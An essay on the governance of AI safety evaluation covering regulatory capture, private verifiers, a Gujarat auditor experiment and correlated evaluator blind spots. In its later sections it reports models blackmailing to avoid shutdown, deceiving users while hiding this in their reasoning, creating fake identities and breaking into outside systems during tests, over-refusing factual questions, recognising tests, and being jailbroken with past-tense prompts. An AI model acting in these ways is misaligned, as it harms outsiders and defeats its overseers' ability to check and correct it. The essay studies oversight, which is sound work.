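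But vetoes can also help an established developer keep a competitor's model off the market. The developer needs to win over only one of the five bodies, so each additional body with a veto gives it another chance.

The opposing argument depends on three conditions: a company can choose who oversees it, its choice affects the overseer's income, and a lenient approval is worth as much as a strict one. American banking met these conditions before the financial crisis. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the Office.

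Supervisors differ in strictness. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The banks could not choose which supervisor examined them next, so the difference was due to the supervisors. The schedule also kept the banks from escaping the stricter supervisor.

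AI developers can choose who checks them under some arrangements but not others. A developer that wants to sell in the EU must satisfy the European Commission, whatever other regulators think. Under the White House commitment, each developer needs only one outside auditor and can choose which one.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would let developers choose among private overseers but have the government decide which overseers may compete for the work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that the system would regulate.

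They begin with two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements for systems that even the designers cannot fully predict. Governments have responded by leaving the details to technical standards bodies, but many of those details are value judgments that industry experts have no democratic mandate to make, such as how much risk to the public a gain in efficiency can justify.

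In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents from self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government audits the regulators to check that their methods still work. Because the regulators compete for clients, they have a reason to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think that such tools are essential and that governments are unlikely to build them.

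The model also suits a world without a central authority. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to the outcomes each country required. Under mutual recognition, one country could accept tests that a private regulator had run in another, and no government would have to give up its own goals.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers could seek certification from a private body authorised by the government. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. One argument for this arrangement is that courts are poorly equipped to settle technical questions on which experts disagree. Another is that a developer afraid of lawsuits may keep quiet about an unlikely but catastrophic danger it discovers, so that it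 can later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Several legislatures have taken up proposals to license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet safety outcomes set by the government. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A Californian bill that offered a shield from liability failed.

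Supporters argue that high-stakes industries already work this way. A Fortune article (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly. A member of Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation, compares verification to a crash test in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. State transparency laws make developers publish their safety frameworks, but a verifier would test the product itself rather than check whether the developer had followed its framework.

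### Who chooses the referee

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the Institute for Law & AI's objection that, under most of these schemes, developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier may lose a client by failing a developer and gain several by being known for leniency. Competition may therefore not improve the service as intended, because the developer is the customer and may want an easy certificate more than a good inspection.

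Proponents propose several safeguards. Governments would license only organisations that could show their independence, and would audit them regularly. In the voluntary scheme, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that had ignored violations, and all developers that relied on it would then lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier with a reputation for leniency. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate.

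These safeguards work only if the government can recognise a lenient verifier. It can do this for bank fraud, because a poor private regulator's clients will soon have too many fraudulent transactions. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal leniency in the same way. If a lenient verifier's clients faced a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that ten years passed without one. The government would have to judge the verifier's methods instead of its results, which takes expertise that governments are said to lack. The separation that Fathom describes is also incomplete if the government sets only a broad outcome and each verifier decides which tests show that a developer has met it.

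The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay claims, whereas a verifier that passes a dangerous model can keep its fee. Developers could still choose their insurers, but they would gain little from a careless one, which would tend to lose money and leave the market. But the incentive stops at the policy's limit, so an insurer that will pay at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

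Another way to remove the developer's choice is to have rivals do the checking. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. A rival has little reason to be lenient, but it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its findings and look for trade secrets.

### An experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measures the effect of letting companies choose and pay their auditors. It reports on a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

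Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the full set of visits and measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

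The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of these for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
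- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

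Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

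| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. The improvement cannot be due to more honest firms joining the new system, because firms that worked under both systems, as 15 did in 2010, reported higher pollution at plants randomly assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

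About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it took such action in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

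Part of the estimate comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped, although other measurements at the same plants suggest that those readings were real. The researchers tested the new system as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

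### From factories to AI models

The most useful finding for AI is that the same firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them, so an evaluator's good reputation is not enough. Developers could pay into a common pool, an outside body could assign evaluators from an approved list, and a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled system for funding them. According to *Anthropic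 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than its own arrangement.

A month later, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Public reports make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. But Anthropic chose both evaluators, and the Gujarat auditors had also sent their reports directly to the regulator.

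Other features of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, enough to make random assignment meaningful, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, but a long assignment gives the evaluator and the developer's staff time to grow close. A developer might also refuse to share its secrets with an evaluator it had not chosen.

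Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Back-checks worked because both teams measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for each. AI evaluators have no agreed test or limit for most dangers. However, a developer can save an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second evaluator could therefore repeat a test on the same version, provided the first had recorded its settings.

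The audits in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Under the White House commitment, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so more truthful reports may have less effect than they did in Gujarat.

That commitment has also led to an argument over who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the commitment does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Two companies could keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition,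 proposes similar measures, including a public register of assessors, published disciplinary decisions and a way for whistleblowers to complain.

The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so the firm would gain if developers had to use accredited firms. Accreditation could also shut out a small research group that is good at finding dangerous behaviour but has never audited a company's accounts or security. Desai partly addresses this concern by arguing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both bring necessary skills. The criticism of the commitment is sound regardless of who makes it, but an accreditation scheme should not let firms like Schellman decide which of their competitors qualify.

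### The accusations of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that leading developers slow down together and give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices. It also asked for laws requiring transparency and outside audits, and for government help with antitrust law. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, replied that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and questioned METR's independence.

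*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Patriot Post, argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb and startups cannot, and that an approval system based on model size would favour Anthropic. It says Meta's open models would suffer most, because they trail the best closed models by only about four months and would otherwise catch up. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. Its factual claims therefore need checking against other sources, though Claude's authorship does not affect the logic of the argument.

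Parts of the charge are weak. A rule that applies only above a certain size would spare most startups, and Meta, which by the column's own figure made more than $60 billion in profit last year, could easily afford an audit. Anthropic has openly tried to influence policy, but under Carpenter and Moss's test that does not by itself show an intention to move policy away from the public interest. Congress has not passed the laws Amodei wants, so no policy has shifted yet, and critics could show at most an attempt at capture. Amodei also committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, which a company interested only in burdening competitors would have little reason to do, although the promise may be good publicity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed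 to slow everyone down.

Sacks's alternative, product liability, would be harder for an established company to use against its rivals, because each company would pay for the harm its own products cause. But courts act after the harm is done, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. In the EU, product liability rules will cover standalone software from 9 December 2026 and will supplement the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

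Other critics share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but want more regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. On this view, the remedy for capture is for the government to write the rules itself. But Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry police itself. That position also suits some companies, and if developers had deliberately brought it about at the public's expense, it would be the kind of capture that weakens rules.

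The complaint on behalf of open models is harder to dismiss than the one about startups. Once a developer has released an open model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. A rule requiring either would effectively ban open release, however much the developer spent on audits. Closed developers would gain from such a rule, but they can also give a genuine safety reason for it, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Their opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei over open models and China all year, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models.

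Both sides stand to gain, so regulators can't settle the argument by looking at motives. They could ask whether a rule restricts open models only where their release adds danger. Requiring every developer to test before release whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would meet that standard, even if open models failed more often than closed ones. A ban on open weights above a certain size, regardless of test results, would need a much stronger justification, especially if closed developers had drafted it.

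## Shared blind spots

Evaluators can be honest, skilled and free of capture and still all miss the same danger. A second check helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. When two evaluators rely on the same test, the second tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, and their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

### How a common cause defeats extra checks

Suppose four evaluators examine one model for one danger. Each has a 20 percent chance of missing it, and a warning from any of them is enough to stop the release. If the misses are independent, meaning that one evaluator's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that all four miss the danger is

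0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about one in 600.

Now suppose that a quarter of each evaluator's misses come from a common cause, such as a shared test that leaves the danger out. Each evaluator still misses the danger 20 percent of the time. But 5 percent of the time the common cause makes all four miss it at once. In the other 95 percent of cases they miss it independently, with a probability of just under 16 percent each. In general, if n evaluators each miss a danger with probability p, and a share b of those misses comes from the common cause, then

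P(all miss) = bp + (1 − bp) × [(1 − b)p / (1 − bp)]^n.

With p = 0.2, b = 0.25 and n = 4, the first term is 0.05 and the second is about 0.0006. So all four evaluators miss the danger about 5 percent of the time, roughly thirty times as often as if their misses were independent.

| Number of evaluators | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a quarter of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
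| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

A fourth or fifth evaluator adds almost nothing, because the common cause makes all of them miss the danger 5 percent of the time, however many there are. Making the evaluators less alike helps more. If the common cause accounted for an eighth of each evaluator's misses instead of a quarter, four evaluators would all miss the danger only 2.6 percent of the time.

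The formula assumes that the evaluators are equally good, that the common cause affects all of them or none, and that their other misses are unrelated. A cause that affected only two of the four would do less damage. Nobody has measured b for AI evaluators, so the figure of a quarter is only an illustration.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The Airbus A310 used two versions of a program to control its slats and flaps. Engineers expected the method to be reliable on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

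*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 randomly generated test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

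Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If the versions had failed independently, at the rates observed for each, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers work with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but overlooked one of the ways this can happen. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced programmer of such systems made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

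People who work separately may make the same mistakes because some parts of any problem are harder than others. This could affect AI evaluators even if they share no tests, staff or funding. Suppose half of all dangers are so obvious that nobody misses them, and four evaluators each independently miss 40 percent of the rest. Each evaluator misses 20 percent of all dangers, but all four miss the same danger 1.28 percent of the time, eight times as often as they would if every danger were equally hard to spot.

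The experiment covered only one problem, and the longest version had about 1,000 lines of code. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

### Did the Basel rules spread a mistake?

The programmers made the same mistakes without any rule encouraging them to. Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that the Basel Committee's common capital rules, by contrast, encouraged banks to all make the same mistake before the 2008 financial crisis.

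Regulators required a bank to hold $80 of capital against a $1,000 business loan, but only $40 against a $1,000 home loan, which they considered safer. The bank needed $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. The same $40 of capital could therefore support either a $1,000 home loan or $2,500 of these securities.

Banks held more of the securities, and in greater concentration, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds. Romano infers that investors outside the Basel rules did not think the securities were a good investment. When prices fell, banks with similar holdings and similar risk models sold at the same time, which pushed prices down further. In a Yale lecture, which the Global Network for Advanced Management describes in *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), she said only that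 with less uniform incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

The main reply is that national rules failed too, and Romano supplies much of the evidence. The United States wrote its own rule letting banks rely on credit ratings for these securities. American regulators could have demanded more capital against risky mortgages without asking anyone abroad, but politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. Specialist mortgage companies, which the states regulated, made many of the loans. The SEC had allowed investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, to assess their own risks.

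Banks also imitate one another without being told to. *Appreciating diversity* summarises several reasons given by the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner, who want regulators to encourage more variety among banks. These include that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and that individual banks have no reason to worry about the risk they add to the whole system by resembling the others. Romano accepts that banks would have herded to some extent without the Basel rules, but thinks the rules set the direction.

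It is impossible to tell how much the common rules contributed to the crisis, because there was no comparable world without them. Canada's banks followed the Basel rules and none of them failed, though Canada also capped how much they could borrow relative to their capital. Romano makes an exception for such caps, which apply equally to every asset and so don't push banks towards the same investments. Her argument is therefore strongest against common rules that favour one way of complying.

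### Language models with the same wrong answers

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, which has revived interest in the method that Knight and Leveson tested. Evaluators do something similar when they use several AI models to check one another. Both practices work better if models from different companies make different mistakes.

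Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

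Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. If that pattern holds, better models will be more reliable checkers individually, but a second model will be less likely to catch what the first one missed. Some of the agreement may be harmless, however, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, two strong models that both get it right will count as sharing an error.

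*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The true gap may be smaller, because the human figure comes from earlier research with other questions, and any surprising event makes most sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

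*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests whether a vote can overcome shared errors. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14 percent of questions. Safety evaluators who settle disagreements by majority vote could reject a correct warning in the same way.

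Anthropic describes research in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had to choose between competing principles in more than 300,000 scenarios. The models responded very differently to many of them. Two models may therefore make the same factual mistake and still disagree about what to do, so evaluators need to measure overlap between models separately for each kind of danger.

### Where AI testing could fail all at once

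A common benchmark is the most obvious reason developers might miss the same risks. Developers already share the Virology Capabilities Test, and no AI-specific test exists for the delivery stage of a biological attack. If a new model mainly helped with delivery, every developer could overlook it. Training all models against one benchmark makes this worse, because developers fix the weaknesses it measures and may leave the others alone. Knight and Leveson gave each program different acceptance tests for a similar reason: a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

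A few organisations test most of the leading models. METR has worked inside Anthropic and investigated OpenAI's agents, and Apollo Research helped OpenAI design its tests for deception. If one of these organisations is wrong about what dangerous behaviour looks like, it could repeat the mistake at each developer it works with.

Additional testers do find additional problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 attempts in July by models under test to compromise real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number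 of separate problems. OpenAI announced the same day that Irregular, another outside tester, had found another case.

These incidents also suggest that the testers shared a weakness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in the same month that models in the British institute's tests were contacting real GitHub users. Two organisations that specialise in safety each failed to keep the models they were testing away from outsiders.

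AI graders are another shared source of error. Evaluations produce far more text than people can read, so testers often ask one model to judge another's answers. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right, and the model it grades gets 60 right. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and on 11 of those they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. The judge also rejects two right answers because it got those questions wrong itself, so it reports a score of 69 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that, in practice, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If several evaluators use the same judge, they will all make this error.

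Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that Apollo Research saw signs of such awareness in 58 percent of its test scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, every evaluator whose scenarios look like tests will get the same false reassurance. Sharing scenarios widely increases this risk, since later models may train on published copies.

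### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to remedy shared blind spots directly by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so that the tests could run.

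OpenAI (2025) reports that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them. They did less well against some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Putting a harmful request in the past tense often worked, as when a tester asked what the most effective ways of promoting racism had been. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. As a result, they made few false statements, but they also gave fewer correct answers than OpenAI's o3.

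To test for deception, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each and found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models. Their written reasoning did differ, however, in a way that matters to anyone who monitors it. When o3 deceived, its reasoning usually stated the plan openly. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret and often avoided any language of deception even as the model misled its user.

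Anthropic's tests relied more on long simulated conversations than OpenAI's did. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. These three models often needed little more than a direct request. All the models from both companies sometimes flattered users, and in simulations all would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned overall than its Opus 4.

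In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o4-mini was among the most robust models, but in Anthropic's simulated conversations it was among the most willing to help with serious crimes. OpenAI mostly disguised a fixed set of forbidden questions, while Anthropic's simulated users could talk to the model at length. An evaluator using only one of these methods would have formed a misleading view of the model.

It is harder to say how much each developer learned about its own products. For Claude, the clearest new finding was the refusal rate, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models had concentrated on misuse and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and it wrote that Anthropic's results broadly matched its own research priorities. But it saw value in scenarios outside its usual range, such as those on whistleblowing and spirituality.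 Even if a rival's report tells a developer little, it can inform the public about weaknesses that the developer knew about but had not disclosed.

Each company's methods may have biased the results. OpenAI had built most of its deception tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the conversations, and its software was poorly suited to OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's automatic grader also made many mistakes. After checking by hand, the company concluded that these mistakes explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own best models on one jailbreak test.

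Neither company thought it could have done all the testing alone. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that no single research team could explore every useful kind of test. But the exchange depended on goodwill between competitors. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated to the exchange. Anthropic has since run one set of simulations on models from six developers. This covers more models but is again limited to a single team's methods.

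### The argument against uniform standards

All this evidence can support a general argument that independent institutions should not share a safety standard:

1. Any standard written now will contain mistakes and gaps.
2. Institutions that adopt it will make the same mistakes and miss the same dangers.
3. Many institutions failing together do far more harm than one failing alone.
4. A common standard is harder to correct than a separate one.
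5. Institutions should therefore keep different standards.

Any standard will almost certainly have gaps, because developers keep discovering abilities they did not expect. Institutions that share a standard may also share its mistakes, depending on what it prescribes. Evaluators may look no further than a single prescribed test, but their methods can still differ if the standard names a danger and lets each evaluator choose how to look for it. Abandoning the standard would not make their errors independent. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked alone and the AI companies in Kim and colleagues' study competed with one another, yet members of each group produced the same mistakes.

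The claim about harm fits banking better than AI. If banks follow different strategies, a bad one may ruin only a few of them, and the rest can keep lending. One sufficiently dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe by itself. Suppose four developers each have such a model, and each applies its own standard with a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model gets through is

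1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

If all four models faced the same equally good standard, and it failed either for all of them or for none, the chance that any would get through would be 20 percent, but all four would get through together. Variety helps when several evaluators check the same model, but can hurt when each model faces only one check. The safer arrangement is for every developer to face the same set of varied checks.

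Common standards can be slow to change. Romano notes that revising Basel requires many countries to agree. But common standards also spread corrections. After Fukushima, Europe's nuclear regulators revised their reference levels for every member at once. Shared tests can also reveal mistakes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the same mathematics benchmark, and Singapore corrected its score as a result.

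Variety also has drawbacks. Results from different methods are hard to compare, as the same three institutes found with their reading test. Different standards also let a company look for the easiest one, as Countrywide did when it changed supervisors. Romano is less worried about this than most. In an earlier paper, which Board Agenda (2011) quotes, she calls regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are most convenient, a "hedge against systemic failure". But it works as a hedge only if companies spread out among different evaluators, because if they all choose the same lenient one, they still end up with a uniform standard that is also poor.

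### Common standards that preserve variety

Institutions can keep most of the benefits of both common standards and varied methods by agreeing on a minimum standard and testing for it in different ways. For example, regulators could limit how much a public model may help a novice make a biological weapon, but let each evaluator choose its own test. One evaluator might give real novices a laboratory task, another might use automated attacks, and a third might examine the model's internal activity. All three could also run one small test the same way, so that outsiders could tell whether differences in results came from the evaluators or the models.

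Someone has to plan how evaluators' methods will differ. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers work out how several components could fail for one reason and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to keep the components from failing together. A group of evaluators could similarly list the tests, graders, data and assumptions they share and, for each one, assign someone to work without it.

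The group also needs a way to approve departures from a standard. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes one for the Basel banking rules. A country that wanted to use a different rule would submit it to peer review. If its peers approved, they would monitor the effects and withdraw permission if the rule increased the risk to the whole system. The group could let an AI evaluator replace a required test on similar terms. But bank capital and losses show up in accounts, while a poor test for a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years, so reviewers would have to run both the old and new tests for a while and compare the results.

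Unpublished tests make it harder for developers to train for an evaluation and for models to recognise it. Evaluators can keep their tests unpublished and still apply a common rule. Knight and Leveson's acceptance tests all used the same generator but gave each program a different set of 200 cases. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) have built a tool called Bloom that could do something similar for AI behaviour. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. If every evaluator used Bloom, however, any flaw in it would become a new common cause of error. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test is any good. Evaluators could reduce that problem by showing current tests to one another and publishing them once they have been replaced.

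Rotation would periodically give each developer a new evaluator. When state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same American banks, the rotation revealed how differently they rated them. But compulsory rotation did not stop false audit reports in Gujarat, because the plants being audited still chose their next auditor. Rotation works best when someone other than the developer picks the replacement and looks for one with different methods, although few qualified evaluators are available.

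When evaluators disagree, a joint report can hide a correct warning, much as the majority vote did on Colombian law, but recording dissent keeps the warning visible. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and a separate one by METR, so readers could compare the three. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be very low but not negligible.

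A warning from one evaluator must prompt some action, but it should not automatically block a release. If four evaluators each independently raised a false alarm about 5 percent of safe models, about 19 percent of safe models would receive at least one. A single warning could instead require another evaluator to repeat the test, and the dissenter could publish its reasons whatever the outcome.

Evaluators could also measure how much their blind spots overlap. Researchers already train models to misbehave, and Gupta and colleagues used some to check that Bloom could tell them from ordinary ones. A regulator could give the same deliberately flawed models to several evaluators without telling them the flaws, then compare which flaws each one missed. This would give a first estimate of b, the share of misses with a common cause. But it would not prove that the evaluators were independent where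 it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs when failures must be extremely rare. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

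## Who answers for a shared standard, and the case for a central authority

Some dangers will get past every evaluator, however much their methods differ. The public will then want to know who is responsible, which is hard to say when a dozen organisations wrote the standard and none of them was in charge.

### Actors, forums and many hands

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as an arrangement in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A court, parliament, regulator or professional body can be a forum if the actor is obliged to answer to it.

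Transparency is only part of accountability. A developer that publishes its safety framework is transparent, but readers can't make it answer questions about the framework. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is also distinct from accountability. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, and its insurer may pay the settlement.

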